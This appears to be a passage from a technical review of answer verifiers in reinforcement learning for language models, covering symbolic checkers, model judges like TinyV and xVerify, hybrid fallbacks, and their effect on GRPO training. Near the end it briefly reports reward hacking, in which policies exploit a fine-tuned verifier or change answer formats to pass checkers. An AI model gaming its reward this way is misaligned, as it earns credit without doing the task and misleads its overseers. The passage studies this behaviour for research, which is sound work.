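4. They discarded duplicates and every attempt whose verdict differed from GPT-4o's, which left about 20,000 examples, and fine-tuned the small model on these for three passes.

Eight attempts at each of 8,000 responses would make 64,000 judgments, so the filter seems to have kept about a third. The aim was to make the model more concise and less prone to overthinking. The filter checked only the verdict, so a judgment with the right label but bad reasoning could stay in the training data.

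Discriminative verifiers are language models that output only the verdict, without writing out their reasoning. xVerify is the best-known family. *xVerify* (2025) describes a dataset called VAR, built from long responses that several language models wrote to difficult questions with objective answers. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled the data over several rounds. The paper reports that the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, beat every other method tested except GPT-4o, and that the larger models beat GPT-4o as well.

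The result is impressive for models of that size, but the training and test data both came from VAR, and GPT-4o helped label them. A fine-tuned model has an advantage on a test that follows the labelling conventions of its training data. Huang and colleagues' test has a milder form of this problem, since GPT-4o labelled both the test data and the data used to train R1-Distill-Verifier.

### The training of TinyV

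TinyV is also discriminative. Xu and colleagues considered using large models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check every rejected answer during training, but judged this too slow and expensive. So they used large models to label the data and trained a small model to reproduce the labels.

The real examples are the responses that Prime Verifier rejected in the earlier audit. Each example consists of the question, the reference answer, the policy's answer and a label, which is "True" if the language models judged the answer correct and "False" otherwise. If responses on which the two models disagreed were also labeled "False", some correct answers have the wrong label.

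Xu and colleagues added synthetic examples to cover more kinds of false negatives. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a question and asked for answers that a checker might wrongly reject, such as a different LaTeX form, a numerical approximation or an equivalent expression. Language models then checked that these answers were correct.

Together, the two sources supplied 638,000 examples. If each of the 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier had rejected supplied one example, almost two-thirds of the collection was synthetic. Xu and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 159,000, half "True" and half "False", and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on it for two passes. They chose this model as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

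Policies trained with TinyV-Think, the version that reasons before giving a verdict, performed about as well as those trained with TinyV, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. The comparison covers only one policy model, so it doesn't rule out that reasoning could help a verifier in other settings.

### Accuracy on ordinary mathematics answers

Huang and colleagues also ran each model verifier on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers without first running a symbolic checker. The table shows each verifier's results, averaged over the four mathematics sets.

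| Verifier | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Symbolic checker | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | General, long reasoning | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General, long reasoning | 98.4% | 92.1% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned, generative | 97.9% | 90.6% |
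| general-verifier | Fine-tuned, generative | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | Fine-tuned, discriminative | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Fine-tuned, discriminative | 99.3% | 95.2% |

On this task, the general models' recall is about the same as Math-Verify's or lower, their precision is lower, and they cost much more to run. They can still be useful as a fallback because they make different mistakes.

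Overthinking probably hurt the smallest DeepSeek model most. It rejected almost a quarter of the correct answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version rejected about 8%. Recall rose from 76% to 91% after the smallest model was fine-tuned into R1-Distill-Verifier, but its input also included the question, which may explain part of the gain.

As with the symbolic checkers, precision makes these verifiers look safer than they are. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 89.9%. If 800 of 1,000 answers were correct, it would accept about 45 of the 200 wrong ones, or 23%. On the same assumption, general-verifier would accept about 8% of them and xVerify-3B-Ia about 4%, close to Math-Verify's rate.

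### Accuracy on harder questions

Li and colleagues' benchmark is a harder test because more than half of its responses are wrong and the answers take more varied forms. They publish accuracy and recall but no false-positive rates, though we can calculate those rates for mathematics. The published mathematics percentages fit a test of 999 responses, of which 362 were correct and 637 wrong. Given those counts, accuracy and recall determine how many wrong answers each verifier failed to reject.

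The table gives the results for mathematics with the full response as input and the longer output limit. The last column gives the reward gap, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.

| Verifier | Recall | False-positive rate (derived) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 5% | 0.43 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 57% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 12% | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 81% | 27% | 0.55 |
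| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75% | 41% | 0.34 |
| general-verifier | 88% | 42% | 0.46 |

(If a verifier failed to give a readable verdict, the result could appear as an error in either column, depending on how the scoring code treated it.)

These figures are far worse than Huang and colleagues' averages. xVerify-3B-Ia accepted 95% of correct answers in their test and 57% here. general-verifier, which seemed the best model in their test, accepted more than 40% of wrong answers here. The questions here are harder, and the verifiers also had to find the final answer in a long response. Li and colleagues also used xVerify's prompt for every model, which may have disadvantaged general-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier because their developers had trained them with other prompts.

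Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are strict and accurate, while general models are more inclusive and accept more wrong answers. That describes xVerify fairly well, but two of the three most lenient verifiers in the table are specialised. Qwen3-14B, a general model, has the highest overall accuracy in this setting, at 91.1%. It might be better to distinguish xVerify from the verifiers that reason at length, although Qwen3-14B also reasons and did well on both kinds of error.

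Two oddities in the published results also warrant caution. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models appear to be swapped between the tables for short and long output. The 3-billion-parameter version has the same recall in both tables, so the apparent swap doesn't affect it. The biology percentages are consistent with a test of only about 249 responses, although the benchmark is supposed to contain around 1,000 per subject, so biology counts for less in the overall averages than the description implies.

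### A verifier that is wrong half the time

Cai and colleagues report much worse results for a model judge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they report 168 false positives and 81 false negatives, or 33.6% and 16.2% of all items.

The error rates must be higher when calculated separately for wrong and correct answers. If each item produced one verdict, at least 81 of the answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong. The judge therefore accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. Similarly, it rejected at least 24% of the correct ones. Whatever the split between correct and wrong answers, the average reward for correct answers can exceed the average for wrong ones by at most 0.04, so a policy trained on these verdicts would get almost no useful signal.

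This count is a poor basis for a general estimate, since several models with 1.5 billion parameters do far better in Huang and colleagues' test. But it shows that the label "LLM judge" guarantees very little about quality, so developers need to test the model and prompt they plan to use on answers like those the policy will produce.

### Why model verifiers accept too much

Cai and colleagues counted twice as many false positives as false negatives, and several verifiers in Li and colleagues' test accepted more than a quarter of wrong mathematics answers. The instructions may be partly responsible. TinyV's prompt describes the task as finding correct answers that a checker has wrongly rejected, which implies that some of the rejected answers are correct. The longer prompt that Xu and colleagues used to label the training data has four worked examples, all of them correct answers. This did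 little visible harm to the labels, since the manual check found only one mistake, but it might bias a weaker model more strongly towards accepting answers.

Some of the leniency depends on how equivalence is defined. Xu and colleagues' list of false negatives includes an answer of 1.3% where the reference is 1.27%. The relative difference is about 2.4%, more than 200 times the tolerance in the SymPy checker that Xin tested. Whether 1.3% is correct depends on the precision the question asked for. Xu and colleagues also treat x¹ and x² as a variant of x₁ and x₂, although x² normally means the square of x. A verifier that learns from such examples will accept answers that a strict examiner would mark wrong.

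TinyV was trained on a sample in which half of the answers were correct, which keeps it from giving the more common label every time. When Cai and colleagues used it to check rejected answers while training another model, it judged only about a quarter of them correct.

Suppose that TinyV assigns each answer a probability *s* of being correct, that these probabilities are accurate for the balanced sample, and that the share of correct answers in use is π. If nothing else changes, accepting an answer is more likely to be right than wrong only when

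$$s > 1 - \pi$$

With π = 0.25, the threshold is 0.75. A verifier that answers "True" whenever *s* is above 0.5 will accept every answer scoring between 0.5 and 0.75, and most of those will be wrong. The size of the effect depends on how many answers fall in that range, which Xu and colleagues do not report. A developer could correct for it by raising the verifier's threshold from 0.5, which is easier with a discriminative verifier because the developer can directly read the probability of its one-word verdict.

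Some model verifiers instead err mostly by rejecting correct answers. The smallest DeepSeek model did this in Huang and colleagues' test, and xVerify rejected more than 40% of the correct mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' test while accepting few wrong ones.

Even the same model can be lenient or strict, depending on how much it is allowed to write. With at most 8 tokens of output, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 92% of the correct mathematics answers and about 30% of the wrong ones. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it accepted 48% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Perhaps writing out a comparison helped it find more differences between the answers, or perhaps the scoring code missed some of the longer verdicts and counted them as rejections. Accuracy alone would not reveal this change, because it only fell from 78.2% to 77.9%.

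## Error rates of the two checks combined

The symbolic checker accepts the easy correct answers first, so the correct answers that reach the fallback are harder to verify. A verifier's accuracy on all answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy as a fallback.

### The formulas

Let $\rho^-_s$ be the share of correct answers that the symbolic checker rejects, and $\rho^+_s$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the answers the checker rejects, let the miss rate *m* be the share of correct ones that the fallback also rejects, and the acceptance rate *a* the share of wrong ones that the fallback accepts.

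A hybrid verifier rejects a correct answer only if both checks reject it:

$$\rho^-_h = \rho^-_s \, m$$

It accepts a wrong answer if the checker does, or if the checker rejects it and the fallback then accepts it:

$$\rho^+_h = \rho^+_s + (1 - \rho^+_s)\, a$$

Since *m* is at most 1 and *a* is at least 0, adding a fallback cannot raise the false-negative rate or lower the false-positive rate. The fallback can accept answers that the symbolic checker rejects, so even if the symbolic checker rejects every wrong answer, the hybrid's false-positive rate is *a*. Because the fallback cannot overturn an acceptance, it could not catch the off-by-one answers that the SymPy design in Xin's audit accepts.

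The formulas don't assume that the two checks err independently, but they require the model's error rates on the answers that exact matching rejects. Using its overall rates can be very misleading. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a verifier on the DeepScaleR problems in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The model rejected 22.6% of all correct answers, and Math-Verify rejected 6.5%. Multiplying these rates gives a false-negative rate of 1.5% for the pair. But the model also rejected about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify rejected, so the actual rate was 3.2%.

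The formulas also show when a fallback widens the reward gap. It does so if

$$\rho^-_s (1 - m) > (1 - \rho^+_s)\, a$$

The fallback narrows the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers when the share of wrong answers it lets in is larger than the share of correct answers it recovers. A good symbolic checker leaves few correct answers to recover. If the checker's recall is 94%, even a perfect fallback can recover only the remaining 6% of correct answers, so a fallback that accepts more than about 6% of the wrong ones must narrow the gap.

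On 500 MATH-500 items, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while their model judge, working alone, wrongly accepted 168. If both judged the same answers, using the judge to recheck the checker's rejections would recover at most 52 correct answers and accept all 168 wrong ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy gives 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and the checker has a recall of 0.94 and no false positives. It accepts 470 correct answers and passes the other 530 answers to the fallback. Only 30 of those 530, or 5.7%, are correct, which is close to the 7% that Huang and colleagues' random baseline gives for Math-Verify's rejections on DeepScaleR.

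Suppose the fallback has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.50 on those 530 answers, as the DeepSeek model did on DeepScaleR. It recovers 15 of the 30 correct answers. Those 15 are 70% of the answers it accepts, so it accepts about 21.4, of which 6.4 are wrong. Its acceptance rate *a* on the 500 wrong answers is therefore 6.4/500, or about 1.3%.

| | Checker alone | Checker with fallback |
|---|---|---|
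| Correct answers accepted | 470 | 485 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 6.4 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Recall | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Reward gap | 0.940 | 0.957 |

Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.968 on DeepScaleR for Math-Verify followed by this model. The formula gives a recall within about 0.001 of the published DeepScaleR value for all ten models they tried as fallbacks.

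The predicted and measured precision agree partly by luck. Math-Verify's own precision on DeepScaleR was 0.995, and including its few false positives lowers the predicted precision to 0.981. The DeepSeek model samples its verdicts at random, so it may have accepted fewer wrong answers in the run that tested the whole hybrid.

### When few answers are correct

The example assumes that half of the answers are correct. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 are correct and the error rates stay the same. The checker rejects 6 correct answers, and the fallback recovers 3 of them. The 900 wrong answers also reach the fallback, which accepts 1.3% of them, or about 12. Roughly four in five of the answers the fallback accepts are therefore wrong.

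| Correct answers per 1,000 | Correct answers the fallback adds | Wrong answers the fallback adds | Precision of the fallback | Precision of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 24 | 2.6 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 500 | 15 | 6.4 | 70% | 98.7% |
| 300 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 11.6 | 21% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 5% | 61% |

With these rates, the fallback accepts more wrong answers than correct ones whenever the policy is right less than 30% of the time. It could look safe on a test where 80% of answers are correct and then give most of its rewards to wrong answers on problems the policy rarely solves.

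The reward gap does not reflect this change because it depends only on the two error rates. It is 0.957 in every row, compared with 0.94 for the checker alone. At 100 correct answers per 1,000, adding the fallback therefore increases the gap but lowers precision from 100% to 89%. Gupta and Joshi report that one study recommends prioritising precision, while another recommends maximising the gap. The gap is the better guide if errors occur at random across answers, but the case for precision is stronger if the wrongly accepted answers share a feature that the policy can learn to reproduce.

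Keeping the error rates fixed probably overstates the fallback's accuracy, because it also tends to be less accurate on harder problems. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics sets, the DeepSeek model's precision on rejected answers fell to 52% and its recall to 33%. The random baseline suggests that about 18% of those rejected answers were correct. Together, these figures imply that the model accepted roughly 7% of the wrong answers that reached it, compared with 1.6% on DeepScaleR by the same method. Both rates are rough because the samples are small. They suggest that on Skywork-OR1 this fallback recovers about 4% of the correct answers and accepts about 7% of the wrong ones, which would narrow the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were correct, the fallback would add about 4 correct answers and 60 wrong ones.

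A better fallback, such as general-verifier, avoids this. By the same estimate, it recovers about 10% of the correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and accepts about 3% of the wrong ones.

Wrong answers are most common early in training on difficult problems. Xu and colleagues trained on problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved at most 20% of the time, with eight rollouts per problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, while the language models that labelled the same rollouts found none for 35%. A fallback could therefore find a correct rollout on the 15% of problems where only Prime Verifier rejected every rollout. On the 35% with no correct rollout, any answer the fallback accepts is wrong.

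The chance that a fallback accepts at least one of eight wrong answers is

$$1 - (1 - a)^8$$

if its errors are independent. With *a* at 1.3%, this is about 10%, so about 3.5% of all problems would have no correct rollout but still produce a reward. A fallback with a recall of 50% would meanwhile find a correct rollout on at least 7.5% of all problems, about twice as many. But if *a* is 5%, which is roughly what xVerify-3B-Ia managed on the harder benchmark described earlier, the chance rises to 34%, and the false rewards reach about 12% of all problems. A fallback that accepts one wrong answer in twenty could thus do more harm than good here, even though that error rate sounds low.

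Errors within a group are unlikely to be fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though some of that correlation may only reflect the problem's difficulty. If a fallback's false positives cluster similarly, they would affect fewer groups but reward more wrong rollouts in each affected group.

The share of correct answers also affects estimates of the symbolic checker's false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV and counting the ones it accepts as false negatives. In the worked example, the true rate is 6%. Using that example's fallback instead of TinyV would give an estimate of 4.4% when half of the answers are correct, because the fallback misses half of the false negatives. When 10% are correct, the estimate would be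 13.4%, because most of the answers the fallback accepts are wrong. The estimate could therefore fall during training simply because the policy had improved.

On very hard tasks, the language-model judge can account for most of the accepted answers. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark built from textbooks and olympiad problems, sends every answer that its rules reject to a DeepSeek judge. In one analysis, the rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and the judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981. The judge accounted for 70% of the accepted answers, so the precision of the whole system depends mainly on the judge. The counts alone don't show how many of the 1,753 were correct. Physics answers take many forms, so the rules may have rejected many correct ones, but the judge's 29% acceptance rate could also mean that it was lenient.

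Chen and colleagues use the judge only to score the benchmark. For training rewards, they use the rules alone, to avoid reward hacking. But one of their evaluation measures counts a sub-problem as solved if the verifier accepts any of eight attempts, so false positives add up as they would in a group of eight rollouts.

### Two views of the same fallback

Huang and colleagues tested each fallback on only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the resulting hybrid on all answers. Both tests used the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers and GPT-4o's labels. The table gives averages over the four mathematics sets.

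| Fallback | Precision, rejected answers only | Recall, rejected answers only | Precision, whole hybrid | Recall, whole hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | – | 0% | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 54% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67% | 54% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 51% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
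| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 55% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79% | 59% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 79% | 62% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90% | 78% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The fallback models' recall ranges from 49% to 86% on the answers Math-Verify rejects. Recall for the whole hybrid ranges only from 95.7% to 98.8%, which makes every fallback look excellent. Most of that recall comes from Math-Verify, which accepts 92.9% of the correct answers before the fallback runs. In the worked example, deciding whether to accept each rejected answer by coin toss would recover half of the correct ones and give the hybrid a recall of 97%, the same as with the DeepSeek model.

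Replacing the fallback with a coin flip would lower the hybrid's precision to 66%, because the coin would also accept 250 of the 500 wrong answers. But precision still hides much of the error of a mediocre fallback, because it is an average of the two checks' precisions, weighted by how many answers each accepts. In the example, the checker supplies 96% of the acceptances, so a fallback 30% of whose acceptances are wrong lowers overall precision by only 1.3 points. The fallback's errors are no longer hidden when the policy rarely succeeds, because the checker then has few correct answers to accept.

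In Huang and colleagues' results on Skywork-OR1, which has harder problems, eight of the ten hybrids have precision below 98%, and the lowest is 94.9%. These results don't support their claim that the hybrid keeps its precision above 98%.

The two sets of results are also slightly inconsistent on Skywork-OR1, where the formula predicts recall 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than that measured for the hybrids. They would agree if Math-Verify's recall had been about 85.5% in the hybrid test, rather than the 87.7% reported for Math-Verify alone. The two tests may have used slightly different data or versions of the checker. The discrepancy is too small to change the comparison between fallbacks.

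The results on rejected answers are much more informative for choosing a fallback, though their precision figures still depend on how many of those answers were correct. Publishing *m* and *a* directly would be better. Gupta and Joshi note that studies of stronger verifiers rarely report the verifier's own false-positive rate, and that TinyV's is unreported. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how many wrong answers a hybrid with TinyV would reward on a harder set of problems. Even published rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, and they can change as the policy learns.

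### Why the hybrid often accepts more correct answers than the model alone

When the rule-based checker runs first, it can accept easy correct answers that the language model might reject after reasoning about them too much. If the model's verdicts stay the same as when it runs alone, the hybrid's recall exceeds the model's by exactly the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and the model would have rejected.

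This share was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its average recall was 76.1% alone and 95.7% when run after Math-Verify, so about 20% of all correct answers were accepted by Math-Verify but would have been rejected by the model. The model still did worse on difficult answers, rejecting about half of the correct ones that Math-Verify had missed, compared with about a fifth of those Math-Verify had accepted.

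Stronger verifiers gain less because they make fewer of these mistakes. The recall of general-verifier rose only from 97.2% alone to 98.8% in a hybrid. Even alone, it had higher recall than eight of the ten hybrids in the table, so running rules first doesn't make up for using a weak model.

The hybrid can also have higher precision than the model alone, even though combining the checks never lowers the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It rises when exact matching accepts many correct answers that the model rejects and adds almost no wrong ones, even if the model accepts the same wrong answers as before.

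## What recovering rejected answers does for training

GRPO scores every rollout against the rest of its group, so a false negative changes the update for all eight rollouts. How much a fallback can help depends on how often false negatives occur and on which problems.

### What a rejection does to a group of eight

The table gives the advantages for two problems, a harder one that the policy solves in two of eight attempts and an easier one that it solves every time.

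| Correct rollouts | Correct rollouts rejected | Advantage, accepted correct | Advantage, rejected correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

As in the earlier inequality example, rejecting one of the two correct rollouts on the harder problem makes the rejected rollout less likely, and rejecting both leaves the policy with nothing to learn from that problem. With one rejection, the update still favours correct answers overall, because the advantages of the two correct rollouts add up to +2.27, about two-thirds of the +3.46 they would get from a perfect verifier. But only the accepted rollout becomes more likely, so the policy learns both to solve the problem and to write the answer in a form the checker recognises.

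A single false negative does more damage on the easier problem. All eight rollouts are correct, so a perfect verifier would give them equal rewards and the group would have no effect. If the verifier rejects one, that correct solution gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. At a false-negative rate of 6%, about 39% of such groups would contain at least one false negative if the errors were independent. Filtering out groups with uniform rewards, as DAPO does, doesn't help, because the false negative makes the rewards differ.

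### How often it happens in training

Xu and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 12 passes over 5,000 difficult problems with Prime Verifier as the reward, then had language models judge the same rollouts again. On average, about 20% of all rollouts were false negatives. If half of the rollouts were correct, the checker rejected 40% of the correct ones, far more than the 14% that Huang and colleagues measured for even the simplest checker on mathematics.

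The choice of problems probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues selected problems on which a distilled DeepSeek model had a low pass rate. If they calculated that pass rate with Prime Verifier, they would have favoured problems whose correct answers it rejects. For their later runs with TinyV, they deliberately chose problems with known false negatives. The 20% therefore comes from a difficult case, and a typical training set should have fewer false negatives.

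The loss was clearest in groups where every rollout was marked wrong. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout in 50% of groups, while the language models did so in only 35%. So the policy had found a correct answer to 30% of the problems that Prime Verifier marked as unsolved. The difference narrowed later in training.

By the end of training, 46.7% of the problems had produced at least one false negative for Qwen2.5-7B, and 50.5% had for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Xu and colleagues suggest that the share rose because the policy was using more answer formats. But the share is cumulative, so it would rise even if the policy kept using the same mix of formats.

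The paper also offers a proof that false negatives slow learning. It measures learning at each step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which is how far apart their probability distributions are, and concludes that accurate rewards produce larger steps. But a larger step isn't necessarily a better one. The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the gap in success rate between the policies trained with and without false negatives is the same at successive steps. If so, both policies are improving at the same pace, and the theorem can't show that one converges sooner. The measured loss of usable groups is better evidence that false negatives slow learning.

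### Errors that cluster by problem

The 39% estimate assumed independent errors, but eight attempts at the same problem often end in similar-looking answers. If the checker can't parse one of them, it may not be able to parse the others.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to an effective sample size:

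$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.70$$

Eight rollouts therefore give less information about the verifier's errors than two independent rollouts would. A larger group averages out those errors more slowly than it would if the rollouts were independent.

Clustering of errors changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. Suppose the checker rejects 14% of correct answers and a group contains two correct answers. If the errors are independent, the checker would reject both in 2% of groups and exactly one in 24%. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.53, it would reject both in about 8% and exactly one in about 11%. The policy would then more often get no reward for either correct answer, but fewer updates would make one correct answer less likely while rewarding the other.

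The 0.53 correlation needs a good deal of caution. Xin acknowledges that it may partly reflect how hard the problems are, but the calculation may also have a more basic flaw. It uses the rule-based checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, but not the human labels that Xin collected for another experiment, and the preprint doesn't explain how it separates wrong verdicts from wrong answers. If it counts every rejection as a checker error, much of the correlation could arise because a policy that fails a hard problem once tends to fail it eight times.

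The results for different forms of answer don't settle this. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.66 for intervals and tuples, but about zero for answers with units. Xin attributes this to the difference between mathematical structure and formatting. But the correlation would also be near zero if a checker rejected almost every answer with units, because the groups would then differ little. A partial run with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66, but Xin treats it as exploratory.

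Xin recalculated the advantages under four sets of rules, ranging from exact string matching to one that handles fractions, percentages and unordered lists. Switching between any two sets changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups, a result that doesn't depend on how the preprint defines an error. The choice of rules therefore hardly matters for a small policy that mostly writes simple answers. By contrast, in Xin's earlier audit, two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the artificially rewritten answers.

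### Gains with a reasoning fallback

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with different verifiers and compared the results on six mathematics benchmarks. Each training step used eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, and each run took about three days on 32 H100 processors. Training raised the policy's average score from 41.0 to 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and to 57.3 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a fallback. The fallback increased training time by 25.7%.

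The 2.3-point gain is smaller than the 3.2 points in the earlier version of the paper, where the averages were 55.1 and 58.3. The difference comes mostly from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. The earlier version scored one attempt per problem, so solving three more problems gave the hybrid a 7.5-point lead there. The later version averages 32 attempts. If the scores on the other five benchmarks stayed the same, as they did for the untrained model, the new averages imply that the AMC lead shrank to about 2 points.

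The measured benefit also depends on the grading method. The benchmark scores come from a rule-based checker, which could put a policy trained with a more flexible verifier at a disadvantage. To test this, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers in the earlier version. The hybrid's lead fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, its 3.7-point lead became a 3.3-point deficit. With the smaller AMC lead from the later version, the overall gain under GPT-4o would be only about 1 point. They write that their conclusions hold under either method. The ranking does hold, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than it appears from a single average.

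They also trained on three datasets with general-verifier as the fallback. The WebInstruct-Verified run uses a different test, GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Training set | Math-Verify's recall | Test score, rules alone | Test score, hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 93.5% | 55.0 | 57.0 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 87.7% | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
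| WebInstruct-Verified | 47% | 41.4 | 45.0 | 3.6 |

The gain should grow as the checker's recall falls. The two mathematics runs don't show this, although Math-Verify missed about twice as many correct answers on Skywork-OR1 as on DeepScaleR. The gain is larger on science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. But the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to seven questions, and a single score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 3.5 points from chance alone. The science result is therefore weak support for the claim by Huang and colleagues that false negatives may do more harm as the data become more diverse.

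The GPQA result has an advantage over the others because multiple-choice answers leave little room for formatting disputes. Any real gain would therefore come from solving the questions rather than from writing answers that the grader recognises.

A more accurate fallback didn't produce a better policy. On DeepScaleR, general-verifier recovered 80% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, compared with 50% for the DeepSeek model, and it was more precise. Yet the policy trained with general-verifier scored 57.0, and the one trained with the DeepSeek model scored 57.3. This difference is too small to be meaningful, which suggests that better recall on a fixed test set does little to improve the policy once the fallback recovers half of these answers.

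All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements raises every score somewhat, especially for runs that fluctuate more. Huang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across random seeds, so we can't directly tell how much of a 2-point gain is luck. They found no sign of reward hacking in the runs described here, but their own fine-tuned verifier did worse because the policy learned to exploit it.

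### Gains with TinyV

Training with TinyV brings a similar benefit with much less overhead. TinyV outputs one word rather than a chain of reasoning, and Xu and colleagues report that it adds 6% overhead to training. The table shows how many points TinyV added over Prime Verifier alone.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
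| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because their answers are hard to verify. Without it, the average gains would be 0.2 and 1.6 points. Most of the 1.6-point gain comes from AMC, where the lead appears to be four questions out of 83. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that TinyV's policies consistently outperform the others.

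A language model grades HardVerify-Math, while Prime Verifier grades the other three benchmarks. The 10-point lead therefore can't come from a symbolic checker rejecting correct answers from the policy trained on rules alone. It could come partly from leniency that TinyV shares with the grader. TinyV's training data may have taught it to accept loosely stated answers, such as 1.3% for 1.27%. Training with TinyV would then put less pressure on the policy to give exact answers, and the language-model grader might not penalize inexact ones.

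Scores on the other three benchmarks may be biased in the opposite direction. Prime Verifier graded them, and it had also been used to train one of the policies, rewarding answers in forms it recognises. The policy trained with TinyV was less strongly trained to use those forms, so its scores may understate how many problems it solved. Having people grade a sample of answers from both policies would show whether either bias exists.

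Xu and colleagues also trained both models on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems with easily verified answers, using only Prime Verifier. These policies scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, 5.6 and 6.8 points below the policies trained with the same verifier on harder-to-verify problems. Training on harder-to-verify problems therefore seems to help even when the verifier often rejects correct answers, although the two problem sets probably differ in other ways.

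A developer who only needs good scores on problems with simple answers might do just as well by training on problems that rules can check as by using a fallback. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.9% on MATH, AMC and Olympiad Bench after training on the DeepScaleR problems, the same as with TinyV on the harder-to-verify ones. But Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the DeepScaleR problems.

### Why a more accurate verifier may add so little

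Gupta and Joshi report an even smaller gain for xVerify. It is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

One likely reason is that policies learn to avoid false negatives. According to Gupta and Joshi, the xVerify paper found that policies learned to add `\boxed{}` to their answers to pass Math-Verify. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. If only one form of an answer earns the reward, GRPO will favour that form, and the false-negative rate will fall without any change to the checker. A test on a fixed set of answers can't capture this adaptation, so it overstates what a better verifier would contribute to training.

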